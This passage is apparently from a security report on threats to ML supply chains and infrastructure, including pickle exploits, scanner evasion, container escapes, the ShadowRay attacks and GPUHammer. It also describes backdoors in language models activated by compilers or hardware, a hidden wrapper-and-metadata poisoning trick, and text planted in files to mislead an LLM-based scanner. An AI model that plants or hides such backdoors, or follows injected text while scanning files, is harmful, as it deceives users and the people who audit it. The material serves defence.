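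Large language models have the same weakness. In *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) attacked seven open models with one to eight billion parameters. Their method finds a layer where a model's normal and optimized versions consistently differ, edits some weights to enlarge the difference, and trains the later layers to respond to it. For the smallest Llama model, they edited only 2.44% of one set of weights in one layer. The main tests used four kinds of two-way decision, including whether a medical treatment was safe and whether an agent should use a tool. The attack's average success rate ranged from 61.7% to 95.4%, depending on how the researchers optimized the model. The best of three simple defences cut the rate to 2% or less, so this attack seems easier to stop than ImpNet. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes a related attack in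 which differences between chips activate the backdoor.

Further training also weakens the attack on image models. In two ten-class models, it reduced the success rate of Chen and colleagues' attack from 100% to 24% and 18%, compared with about 10% by chance. A hospital that trained a downloaded model further on its own slides would probably get some protection without intending to.

Chen and colleagues also looked for accidental triggers in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and reported finding them in 31. They used an algorithm to create images on which a model's top two answers were almost tied, so that a tiny rounding difference could change the result. The finding is less alarming than it sounds because the triggers were large, nobody had planted them, and an attacker who can feed a model a specially made image usually has easier ways to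 fool it.

The deliberate attacks are a good reason to test a model in the exact form it will run in, with the same compiler, settings and type of chip. Some detectors won't work on a compiled model because they need gradients, and compiled files often leave out the code that calculates them. PyTorch's own compiler can still produce gradients, so a team that uses it can run those detectors. A hospital that can wait a little longer for each slide could also skip the compiler.

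### Whether anyone has done this outside a laboratory

All of these backdoors are research demonstrations. There is no well-documented public case of an attacker using altered loss code or a compromised deep-learning compiler to put a backdoor in somebody's model.

The closest thing to a real-world case of a compiler planting a backdoor comes from a survey, *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), which credits the security company Protect AI with the first confirmed compiler-level examples. According to the survey, people had uploaded models to public sites with hidden branches that were added when the models were exported or saved. This would show that backdoored model files exist, but it's weak evidence of a compromised compiler, because a person can also edit an exported file by hand.

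Compilers for ordinary software have been attacked. In 2009, a virus attacked the compiler for the Delphi programming language, as jpluimers (2016) notes in the blog post *Ken Thompson*. The PyTorch compromise of December 2022 came close to a compiler attack on models, because the fake torchtriton package impersonated Triton, a compiler for GPU programs. The attacker's code was in a position to tamper with models, but the attacker used it to copy passwords and keys.

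Stealing credentials is easier than planting a backdoor and benefits the attacker immediately, which may explain why attackers have preferred it. But a successful backdoor would be hard to notice, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that there haven't been any.

### When training can't be repeated exactly

Rounding usually gives two untampered training runs different weights, so the hospital team can't detect tampering by retraining its model and comparing hashes. Comparing accuracy instead would be far too crude a test, because normal differences between runs could easily hide the backdoor's effect. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) cites a case in which repeating the same training run on different platforms changed accuracy by 2.9%. The blind backdoors reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points when they weren't also evading a detector.

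Wheeler considered allowing inexact matches between compilers, but warned that proving a difference harmless can be extremely difficult when an adversary may have caused it. This is even harder with model weights, because nobody can tell what the differences do by reading them.

The alternative is to make training repeatable. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish two levels of this. Training is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, which many frameworks already offer as a setting. It is bitwise reproducible if it gives exactly the same result on different kinds of hardware, which is much harder. The researchers, from the company Gensyn, had to fix several things:

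- **The order of additions.** Every machine adds numbers in the same sequence, even if another would be faster.
- **Rounding.** Some chips can multiply and add in one operation and round once, while others round twice. Gensyn's software always rounds twice.
- **Very small numbers.** Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, so the software makes other chips do so too.
- **Random numbers.** Each one depends only on a starting value and its position in the sequence, not on how many processors share the work.
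- **The order of the data.** The model sees the same text in the same order however many GPUs are training it.

Gensyn used this method to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, and published the data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat a single step and check that the result is identical. Repeating the whole run on one machine isn't feasible, so the plan is for many people to check different steps.

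Larger developers are moving in the same direction. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end. *CertiSum* (November 2026) reports identical training on AMD and Nvidia GPUs using a low-precision number format, often faster than training in a common 16-bit format. Exactly repeatable training is still unusual, but the Australian Signals Directorate's advice to make models reproducible looks more realistic than it would have a few years ago.

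If training is repeatable and the attacker altered only the machines that trained the model, an auditor could expose a blind backdoor by repeating training steps with clean code. Repeating an altered step would give a different result. If the attack changed a tenth of the steps, checking 44 at random would give a 99% chance of including at least one altered step. If it changed one step in a thousand, the auditor would need to check about 4,600 for the same chance.

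An auditor can check a model by repeating its training and comparing the results. If the malicious code is in the published training program, the results will match because both models will have the same backdoor. The same thing happens if the auditor installs the same compromised package as the developer. Using different hardware helps against a bad chip or GPU compiler, but not against a compromised library that the auditor and developer both use. Repeating the training also doesn't reveal anything that a compiler adds afterwards.

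The hospital team could check a small classifier without Gensyn's software by training it twice with deterministic settings, on two separately managed machines with the same type of GPU and the same software versions, and comparing the hashes. This would be a good check on a shared cluster that the team doesn't control. To catch a bad package, the team would still have to compare its packages with their public source and have someone read the code that calculates the loss.

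## Pre-trained model files that carry malicious code or behaviour

A team that starts from somebody else's model often has only a file of weights, without the original data and code needed to repeat the training run. Teams accept this because fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new examples, takes much less time and computing power than training one from scratch. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that training an image model can take weeks on many processors, while fine-tuning an existing one can take a few hours on a single GPU. Fine-tuning works because a model that has learned to detect edges and simple shapes can use that ability on almost any picture. The hospital team would probably download a general image model and fine-tune it on its own slides.

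Hugging Face is the largest source of pre-trained models. It hosted over 1.8 million models in July 2025, according to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025).

A downloaded model can do harm in two ways. Its file can contain code that attacks the computer as soon as someone opens the file, usually during development. Or the file can be safe to open but contain weights with a backdoor, which does damage once the model is in use. Most defences against malicious code do not protect against malicious weights.

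### How opening a file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object, such as a model, to a file. An ordinary PyTorch model file is a compressed pickle. It holds instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out in order when a program opens the file. Most of the instructions create simple values such as numbers and lists, but some import a function by name, and others call that function with inputs from the file.

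This lets programmers save complicated objects without designing a file format for each. It also lets a file run operating-system commands through a function included with every copy of Python. These commands run with all the permissions of the person who opened the file, possibly before the program has received a model. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about this risk back to 2011.

### The hundred models of February 2024

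In February 2024 the software company JFrog reported around 100 models on Hugging Face with malicious payloads. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* describes a system the company built to scan every new model several times a day, mainly for code in the model files. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, 95% of the flagged models used PyTorch and the rest used TensorFlow Keras, another framework whose files can contain code. About half could hijack objects, the building blocks of a running program, and about a fifth opened a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to the attacker's and run commands from it.

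JFrog's main example was goober2, a model from a new user called baller423. Loading it opened a reverse shell on Windows, Linux or macOS. The shell connected to an address on a South Korean research network, which suggests that a researcher made the model, though an attacker could have been using a hacked university computer. After goober2 was gone, JFrog found the same code in other models, which connected to different addresses. The page for one of them told people not to download it. Users reported that another model from the same account was dangerous, which JFrog took to mean that it had real victims.

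To learn what the attacker wanted, JFrog set up a decoy computer with fake secrets and the usual data-science tools, and connected it to the attacker's server. Nobody sent a command, and the connection ended after a day.

JFrog thinks that most of the "malicious" payloads on Hugging Face came from researchers or people seeking bug bounties, but it gives no exact number. Some payloads only opened the calculator to prove that code could run, and JFrog had uploaded one itself to show that such a payload could evade the site's scan. JFrog says its count of 100 covers only harmful payloads, so it is unclear how many of the harmless tests are included. But a model that opens a working shell to a real address is dangerous whoever uploaded it.

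A later JFrog study found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models, according to Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*. That is at most 0.04%, far below the rough estimate of 1% for new PyPI projects.

### Scanners and the files that evade them

Hugging Face checks pickle files with a tool called Picklescan. The site puts a warning on suspicious files but generally still lets people download them. Picklescan relies heavily on a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker can try to find one that isn't on the list. An attacker can also try to stop the tool from reading the file properly.

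In January 2025 ReversingLabs reported two models that Picklescan had failed to flag, and named the technique "nullifAI". In each model, the pickle began with a reverse shell, followed soon after by an error. Python carries out instructions as it reads them, so the shell would open before Python reached the error. Picklescan first checked whether the whole file was valid, so it stopped without reporting the dangerous function. ReversingLabs confirmed this by adding one byte near the end of a harmless file of its own. Picklescan no longer gave a warning, but the code still ran.

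The two models were also compressed in the 7z format instead of ZIP, which probably helped them evade the scanner, Picklescan. But PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files.

A scanner has to predict what the loading software will do with a file, and an attacker can exploit any wrong prediction. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) tried three popular scanners on seven files that other researchers had packaged in unusual ways, and none of the scanners could examine them. They also found a new attack on pickle, which lets a file refer to a function by a number that Python looks up in a table. A malicious file can change the table before the lookup. A scanner called ModelScan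 examined two such files and missed the attack in both.

Qin and colleagues then compared the scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could examine.

| Scanner | Files examined | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| Picklescan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
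| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The older scanners raise so many false alarms because harmless and malicious files use some of the same functions. Many harmless image models, for example, call a function that looks up part of an object, which an attacker could also use. DITTO traces what a file would do without carrying out the risky steps, then uses a language model to judge whether this looks like normal loading. Its accuracy depends on the language model. GPT-4.1-nano missed 24 of the malicious files, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. This failed in the researchers' preliminary test, but they accept that a more sophisticated attempt might work.

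Malicious files are rare, so even a scanner with a low false-alarm rate can flag more harmless files than malicious ones. If one pickle file in 1,000 is malicious, DITTO would flag about seven harmless files for each malicious one, and Picklescan about 287. Everyday files may cause fewer false alarms, because the researchers deliberately included some files that Hugging Face had marked unsafe or failed to scan. But of 8,859 pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned in popular new repositories, it had labelled 2,998 "caution". That is about a third, and people will soon ignore a warning that common. It had labelled another 21 "unsafe", but Qin and colleagues inspected them all and found nothing malicious.

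### Restricted loading and safetensors

A program can also protect itself while it opens the file by calling only functions on a short approved list. PyTorch added such a mode, called "weights only", in 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. PyTorch's documentation described the mode as safe.

The researcher Ji'an Zhou then found that a malicious file could still run code, according to Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published that April, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail* describes another flaw in the same mode, which let a file corrupt the computer's memory and perhaps run code. It was published on January 27, according to Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026), and version 2.10.0 fixed it. The mode is still worth using, but only in an up-to-date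 version of PyTorch.

A more persistent problem is that the approved list excludes many harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered models only as pickles, and 15.4% contained at least one that would not load in this mode. Some libraries switch the mode off so that their models will load. One is flair, a language-analysis library with a model downloaded over a million times. Anyone who follows its loading instructions loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

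Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loader that makes a separate list of approved functions for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need. In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, both PickleBall and PyTorch's mode blocked every malicious model. PickleBall loaded 80% of the harmless models, compared with 62% for PyTorch's mode.

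The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, avoids the problem by storing only a short header and the numbers that make up the weights. The header describes each tensor, a grid of numbers that forms part of the weights. The program has to get the model's structure from elsewhere, but the file contains no instructions for it to carry out. Independent auditors have examined the format. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the site's default format, and its developers are working to build it into PyTorch.

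The move to safetensors, a safer file format, created a new dependency on a Hugging Face bot that converted models and sent the results to their owners as proposed changes. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate the bot, then propose changes to any repository whose owners trusted it.

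Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle model in March 2025. Qin and colleagues found pickle files in only 9.3% of 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Most popular new models therefore seem to avoid the format, but its overall use may not have fallen as sharply, because people still download older models.

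Pickle remains in some prominent places, including an OpenAI repository with a file that gets 7.2 million downloads a month. Many repositories also keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors one, and people who fine-tune a model sometimes add a pickle file of their training settings. A team therefore needs to check which files its software opens.

### Weights that misbehave

A model stored in a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor. Research on backdoors in neural networks largely began with *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues described a user who either pays someone else to train a model or downloads a trained one. The user tests the model on images that the attacker has never seen and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The attacker can train the model in any way, as long as it passes this test.

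The attacker adds training images that contain a trigger and have the wrong label, much as the altered loss code did in memory. In principle, an attacker could build one network to recognize road signs and another to detect the trigger, and have the second override the first. In the experiments, a single network of the usual design learned to do both.

One of these networks recognized US traffic signs, and its trigger was a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. It mistook more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker for speed-limit signs. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%.

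The researchers also retrained a backdoored network for US signs to recognize Swedish ones, much as a team would fine-tune a downloaded model. The retrained network still worked well on clean images, but adding the trigger cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Fine-tuning often changes only a network's last few layers, so earlier layers that respond to the trigger can remain. The hospital team therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, even though fine-tuning greatly weakened the compiler-activated backdoors.

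The attacker could exploit such a backdoor in the hospital only if the trigger appeared in a slide image. They could choose a trigger that some slides already contain, such as the ink pathologists sometimes use to mark tissue. A common trigger would affect more patients but would also be more likely to appear in the team's test slides.

### An honest model with altered software around it

A model can also seem to misbehave when its weights are fine. Language models usually run inside a wrapper, a program that turns the user's question into a prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper reads its settings from configuration files, sometimes called metadata. Model repositories often supply the wrapper and these files along with the weights.

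Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, published in August, imagine a malicious developer who takes an honest model, changes its wrapper and metadata, and uploads the bundle again. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two strings of code that look meaningless. Each time the model answers, the wrapper makes two checks:

1. It combines the marker with a secret key and compares the result with the first string.
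2. It calculates a hash of its own code, ignoring spacing and comments, and compares this with the second string.

If both match, the wrapper changes the model's answer before the user sees it. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer. Editing the wrapper's code while investigating a strange answer would change the code's hash and stop the strange behaviour.

The researchers tested 15 language and image-and-language models, and the wrapper made the correct decision every time. In the five models used for the main tests, the change was visible or took effect in 91% to 100% of outputs. The changes were harmless, such as adding a banner or a disclaimer. Reordering recommendations worked only 17% of the time, mostly because many answers contained no list to reorder. In six tests with a clear right answer, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points, so an ordinary benchmark probably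 wouldn't reveal the tampering.

Scanning the metadata, scanning the wrapper and filtering suspicious text each left the change working in 68% to 80% of outputs. Signing the weights but not the wrapper or metadata left it working in 75% to 82%. Oddly, this last defence had some effect even though it never checks the altered files. Arif and colleagues attribute differences in success to how each task displays and reads the answers, so some of the apparent benefit of the other defences may have the same cause.

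The experiment mainly shows a way to hide tampering, because anyone who controls the program that displays an answer can already change the answer. The attacker also has to get the secret key onto the victim's machine separately, for example as an environment variable, because the key isn't in the published files. The paper assumes that the attacker can't run other code on that machine, and its main text doesn't explain how the key would get there. A careful reviewer might also be suspicious of a formatting program that checks its own hash.

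### What each check can show

| Check | Malicious code in the model file | Backdoored weights | Altered wrapper or metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Finds most known methods, with false alarms | Finds nothing | Finds some changes |
| Safetensors | Leaves no place for it in that file | No protection | No protection |
| Signature on the weights only | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals changes made after signing | No protection |
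| Signature on every file | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals changes made after signing | Reveals changes made after signing |
| Behavioural tests | May run the code before anyone notices | Work only if the tests include the trigger | Work only if the change is active during the test |

A signature confirms who released a file but not that the file is safe, as the malicious LiteLLM images showed, so it works best against impostors. It could expose a re-uploaded bundle like the one in the conjunctive poisoning paper, or the fake OpenAI repository in PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*, if users knew whose signature to expect. A signed record of how the publisher trained the model is harder to check, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, because repeating the training rarely produces the same file.

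Signatures also matter because developers depend on Hugging Face, which can itself be breached. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an attacker's AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset to the site, used it to exploit flaws in the company's data-processing pipeline, and stole internal credentials. The company saw no evidence that the attacker had changed public models. An attacker who did change a model might also change the hash shown on the site, but a signature made with a key that the publisher kept elsewhere would still expose the change.

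Behavioural tests are very unlikely to find a rare trigger. If one slide in 10,000 contained the trigger, a test on 1,000 slides would have about a 10% chance of including even one. Even then, the team would see a single wrong answer, which would look like an ordinary mistake. Testing the whole system, including its wrapper, is better than testing the model alone. But the altered wrapper in the conjunctive attack would still behave normally on a test server that lacked the secret key.

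The hospital team should therefore prefer a safetensors file from the original publisher, record the hash of every file that comes with it, and read any code before running it. If the model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it in an isolated container that has no network access and no keys, and copy out only the safetensors file. This protects the hospital's computers, but the weights could still contain a backdoor. No check available to the team can rule that out, so who trained the model matters more than how well it scores.

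## Shared cloud machines, container escapes and exposed clusters

Even if the hospital team trusts the publisher of the model it fine-tunes, training on rented GPUs puts the patients' slides and the new weights on another company's machine. Other customers may be using that machine at the same time.

Several layers of software lie between the GPU and the team's training code, and who controls them depends on what the team rents. It might rent a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system but shares a physical machine with others. Or it might use a container service, where the customer supplies a container and the provider runs it. Control is usually split like this:

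| Layer | What it does | Virtual machine | Container service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical machine | Supplies the processors, memory and GPUs | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Divides the physical machine into virtual machines | Provider | Provider, if there is one |
| Operating system | Runs programs and keeps them apart | Customer | Provider |
| GPU driver | Lets programs use the GPU | Customer | Provider |
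| Container software | Starts containers and connects them to the GPU | Customer | Provider |
| Cluster scheduler | Decides which machine runs which job | Customer | Provider |
| Packages, training code, data | Do the team's own work | Customer | Customer |

The division of responsibility between provider and customer varies. For example, many providers offer virtual machines with a GPU driver already installed, and a customer may wrongly assume that the provider also updates it. The Australian Signals Directorate advises customers to set out shared responsibilities in the contract. A university cluster such as Hawk resembles a container service, because its administrators run nearly everything except the users' own jobs.

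### How a container could take over its host

A container has its own files and can't normally see programs outside it, but it shares the operating system of its host, the machine it runs on. To use a GPU, it also needs access to the host's driver, which Nvidia's Container Toolkit provides. Each time a GPU container starts, the toolkit runs small helper programs, called hooks, on the host with full administrator rights.

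In July 2025 Wiz disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in one of these hooks. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook accepted environment variables from the container's image, the package of files from which a container starts. Environment variables can change how a program behaves, so the author of a malicious image could use them to run code inside the hook. That code would run outside the container and control the host.

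The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity. An attacker must first be able to run ordinary code on the machine, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025). This requirement would be a real obstacle on a hospital's private server, but every customer of a container service meets it, because the service exists to run customers' code.

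Someone who controls the host can read the files and memory of every container on it. If the hospital's training job shared the machine, the attacker could copy its slides and weights. They could also change the weights during training, before anyone hashed the finished model. The team would then sign the tampered model and install it in the hospital.

A firewall doesn't prevent this attack, because the malicious code arrives inside the image. A company whose GPUs have no connection to the internet could still be attacked if an engineer ran a malicious public image.

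Wiz estimated that the flaw could affect thousands of organizations, since many cloud companies' AI services rely on the toolkit. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* includes a July 18, 2025 assessment by CISA that lists exploitation as "none", though that was too early to rule out later attacks. The danger to other customers is real, because a few months earlier Wiz had used similar container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and at the cloud company DigitalOcean.

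Nvidia fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. Teams that couldn't update immediately could switch off the faulty hook. Nvidia also updated its GPU Operator, which manages the toolkit across a cluster. A notice from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, lists version 25.3.1 as fixed. Wiz lists that version as affected, but its repair instructions are for earlier versions, so the listing is probably a mistake.

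Providers had only two to four days to install the fix before Wiz published a working example of the attack on July 17. Wiz had reported the flaw to Nvidia on May 17 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Wiz dates Nvidia's public bulletin to July 15, but the copy in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025), an alert from a French academic security team, is dated July 13. Meanwhile, customers of container services had to wait for their provider, which controls the toolkit, to install the fix.

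### The earlier flaw and its incomplete patch

In September 2024, Nvidia patched an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, which also scored 9.0 and let a container escape to its host, according to The Hacker News (2025). It was a "time-of-check time-of-use" flaw, in which a program checks that something is safe and uses it a moment later, so an attacker can get past the check by changing it in between.

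Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reported that patched systems could still be open to a container escape. Nvidia fixed a related flaw, CVE-2025-23359, in version 1.17.4. TechRadar's *Nvidia systems could be facing another worrying security flaw* reported that this flaw had a severity score of 8.3 and that Wiz described it as a way around the first patch.

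A provider that installed the September patch on the day it came out would therefore have remained vulnerable while believing it was safe. In about ten months, Nvidia fixed three serious escapes in one tool. Providers should keep installing the updates, but they should also expect another escape and make sure it can't reach other customers.

### Virtual machines as a second barrier

Wiz draws the same conclusion, that containers "are not a strong security barrier". It recommends adding at least one stronger barrier, such as virtualization.

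Containers on the same host share one operating system, so a single flaw in it, or in a privileged tool like Nvidia's, can expose them all. If every customer instead has a separate virtual machine with its own operating system, someone who escapes from a container gains control of only the virtual machine they were already renting. To reach the hospital's data, they would need a second flaw in the hypervisor or the hardware.

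Virtual machines protect customers from each other only if the provider puts different customers in separate virtual machines. A service could run ten customers' containers inside one virtual machine, and an escape from any of them would expose all ten. The hospital team should therefore ask a provider whether any other customer's code runs under the same operating system as theirs, not just whether the provider uses virtual machines.

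Virtual machines cost more to run than containers. Each one needs memory for its own operating system and takes longer to start, and providers usually can't pack small GPU jobs together as tightly. The slower start hardly matters for a two-day training run but matters much more for a service that starts a container for each request, which helps explain why some providers rely on containers alone. Hypervisors have flaws too, and a virtual machine won't necessarily protect a customer from memory faults in a shared GPU.

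### Confidential computing

An ordinary virtual machine protects customers from each other but not from the provider, whose hypervisor can read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. An attacker who takes over the hypervisor gets the same access. Confidential computing is a way to use a rented machine without giving its operator this access:

1. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the provider's software can't read. A GPU that supports the feature blocks the host from reading its memory and encrypts the data that passes between it and the processor.
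2. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware produces a signed record of the software it loaded. This is called remote attestation.
3. The customer checks the signature and compares the record with the software they expected.
4. If everything matches, the customer sends the key that decrypts the data.

The hospital could store its slides encrypted on the provider's disks and release the key only to a virtual machine that passed this check. Someone who then took over the host would find the slides encrypted in memory as well as on disk.

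The protection doesn't guard against software inside the virtual machine. If the team installed a malicious package like LiteLLM 1.107.0 there, the package could read the decrypted slides like any other program on the machine. Remote attestation, like a signature, can't show that the expected software is harmless. The provider can still switch the machine off or delete its disks. The customer now also has to trust the chip maker, whose designs can contain flaws. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to attack the hardware directly, and a program on the same processor can sometimes infer secrets from the timing of shared components.

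Encrypting data on its way to the GPU takes time, so a job that constantly moves data between processors and GPUs can slow down a lot, while one that loads its data once and then calculates for hours may barely slow down. Someone also has to update the list of expected software after each routine driver update, because the update changes the signed record. For five engineers training on slides with the patients' names removed, this is probably more work than it's worth. It makes more sense for a hospital whose rules require that no outside company be able to read the images, or for a company whose model weights are worth stealing.

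### Ray clusters that anyone could use

The ShadowRay campaigns attacked clusters running Ray, an open-source program from the company Anyscale that spreads training and other work over many machines. Users submit jobs to Ray's dashboard, and Ray runs them on the cluster. Until November 2025 Ray had no built-in authentication, so anyone who could reach the dashboard over a network could run any command on the cluster. Virtual machines and confidential computing would not have protected the victims, because the attackers didn't have to escape from anything.

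In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* revealed the first campaign, in which attackers used other people's clusters to mine cryptocurrency. The earliest miner Oligo Security found dated from February 21, 2024. Oligo Security also claimed that the attacks had lasted at least seven months, but its evidence for this was weaker: an address used by the attackers had been accepting connections since September 5, 2023.

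The clusters also held database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. Some had Hugging Face tokens, which an attacker could have used to overwrite a company's published models and so compromise people who had never used Ray. Oligo Security warns that the attackers could also have tampered with models during training, but its examples are of cryptocurrency mining and exposed secrets.

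### Whether missing authentication was a flaw

Researchers had reported Ray's lack of authentication in 2023, along with four other problems. The missing authentication received the number CVE-2023-48022 and a severity score of 9.8. Anyscale fixed the other four problems, but its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that this one was not a vulnerability "or even a bug". Ray exists to run whatever code its users send it, so Anyscale expected them to keep untrusted machines away from the whole cluster and said so in the documentation. The company had considered adding authentication but feared that people would trust it too much and neglect network security. It still promised to add authentication in a future release as an extra layer of protection.

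The official record, NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, labels the vulnerability "Disputed". Oligo Security thinks this label did harm, because many security scanners ignore disputed entries. A team could have scanned its cluster and received no warning. There was also no fixed version to install. Many Ray setup templates made the dashboard accept connections from every network the machine was on. The industry experts Oligo Security spoke to didn't know that the dashboard accepted jobs.

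Anyscale was right that authentication can't replace a firewall. But when the attacks became public, it pointed out that its own hosted clusters already had authentication, so it evidently found the extra layer useful there. The attackers found victims by sending test jobs to dashboards across the internet and checking which jobs ran. Requiring a secret token would have stopped this, even on clusters whose owners had never read the documentation.

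### The second campaign

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, November 2025) described another campaign by different attackers, which may have begun in September 2024. Once the attackers had access to one machine, they used Ray's normal scheduling features to run their miner on every other machine in the cluster. They also used compromised clusters to look for new victims, so the attack spread by itself. Some of their code appeared to come from a language model.

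The miner was hard to notice. It was designed to use only about 60% of a cluster's processors, ran under a name that looked like part of the operating system, and shut down rival attackers' miners. On one cluster, Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle while the miner was using them. An engineer who checked only the dashboard might have discovered the miner only through slower training or a larger bill.

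One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, and they had moved to GitHub by November 10. When GitHub blocked them on November 17, they opened a new account within two hours.

Lumelsky and Elbaz counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet. They compare this with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign, but a caption in the same post calls the increase tenfold, which would put the earlier total at 20,000 or more. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) reported only 315 affected hosts in March 2024. Part of the gap may come from what each company counted, since a cluster of many machines may expose only one to the internet. Some of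 the 230,000 servers were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't say how many servers attackers had taken over.

### Authentication arrives in Ray

Ray gained token authentication in version 2.52.0, released in November 2025, two years after Anyscale's promise. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) explains that every part of the cluster now checks for a shared secret and drops requests that lack it. Users still had to switch it on. The security company VulnCheck registered the unsafe default as a new vulnerability, but the organizers of the CVE system had it withdrawn that December. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, this was because it was not a valid vulnerability under "the vendor's product security model", essentially Anyscale's argument from 2023.

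According to Ray's documentation, authentication is on by default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from version 2.61. Anyscale postponed this change partly because it can break existing setups, since every machine and every user's computer then needs the same token. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted unless the team adds encryption, so someone who can watch the network can copy one and keep using it.

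A separate flaw, CVE-2025-62593, let attackers reach Ray even when it was kept off the internet. If an engineer running an older version on their own computer opened a malicious web page in Firefox or Safari, the page could send commands to Ray through the browser. Version 2.52.0 fixed this too. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reported that in August 2026 CISA confirmed attackers were exploiting the flaw and gave US federal agencies three days to update or stop using Ray. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, points out that a token would have blocked the attack even without the fix, because the malicious page can't read or guess the token.

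The hospital team may not need Ray, since a small classifier can train on a single machine. If it uses Ray, it should turn on authentication, keep the dashboard off every public network, and connect to the dashboard over encrypted SSH. Projects that must keep their data separate should run on separate clusters. Ray has no access controls between developers on the same cluster, so anyone with the token for one project's jobs could read another project's slides.

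## Flipping bits in GPU memory and other hardware risks

Two customers who share a GPU may have separate accounts and containers, but their data can still be stored side by side in the same memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, one program changes another program's data by repeatedly reading the memory next to it.

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. To read a bit, the chip has to open its whole row, which drains a little charge from the rows nearby. The chip regularly refreshes every row to restore its charge. But if a program opens the same rows often enough between refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or 1 to 0. Researchers described this in ordinary computer memory in 2014.

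### GPUHammer

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits this way on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory. Cloud companies also rent out this card.

The card refreshes each row about every 23 milliseconds, and the researchers had to open a row at least 12,300 times in that period to flip a bit nearby. As a defence, the memory seems to track up to 16 busy rows in each bank, or section of a chip, and refresh their neighbours early. The researchers got past this by opening up to 24 rows in turn, using many parallel threads. That gave about 393,000 openings per refresh period, or roughly 16,400 for each row.

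They spent about 30 hours on each of four banks, around 1% of the card's memory, and found eight bits that flipped. They then used some of these bits to attack image models:

1. The attacker hammers their own memory until they find a bit that flips.
2. They release the piece of memory that contains this bit but keep the rows next to it.
3. The victim's program loads a model, and some of its weights go into the piece that the attacker released.
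4. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows again and flips a bit in one of the weights.

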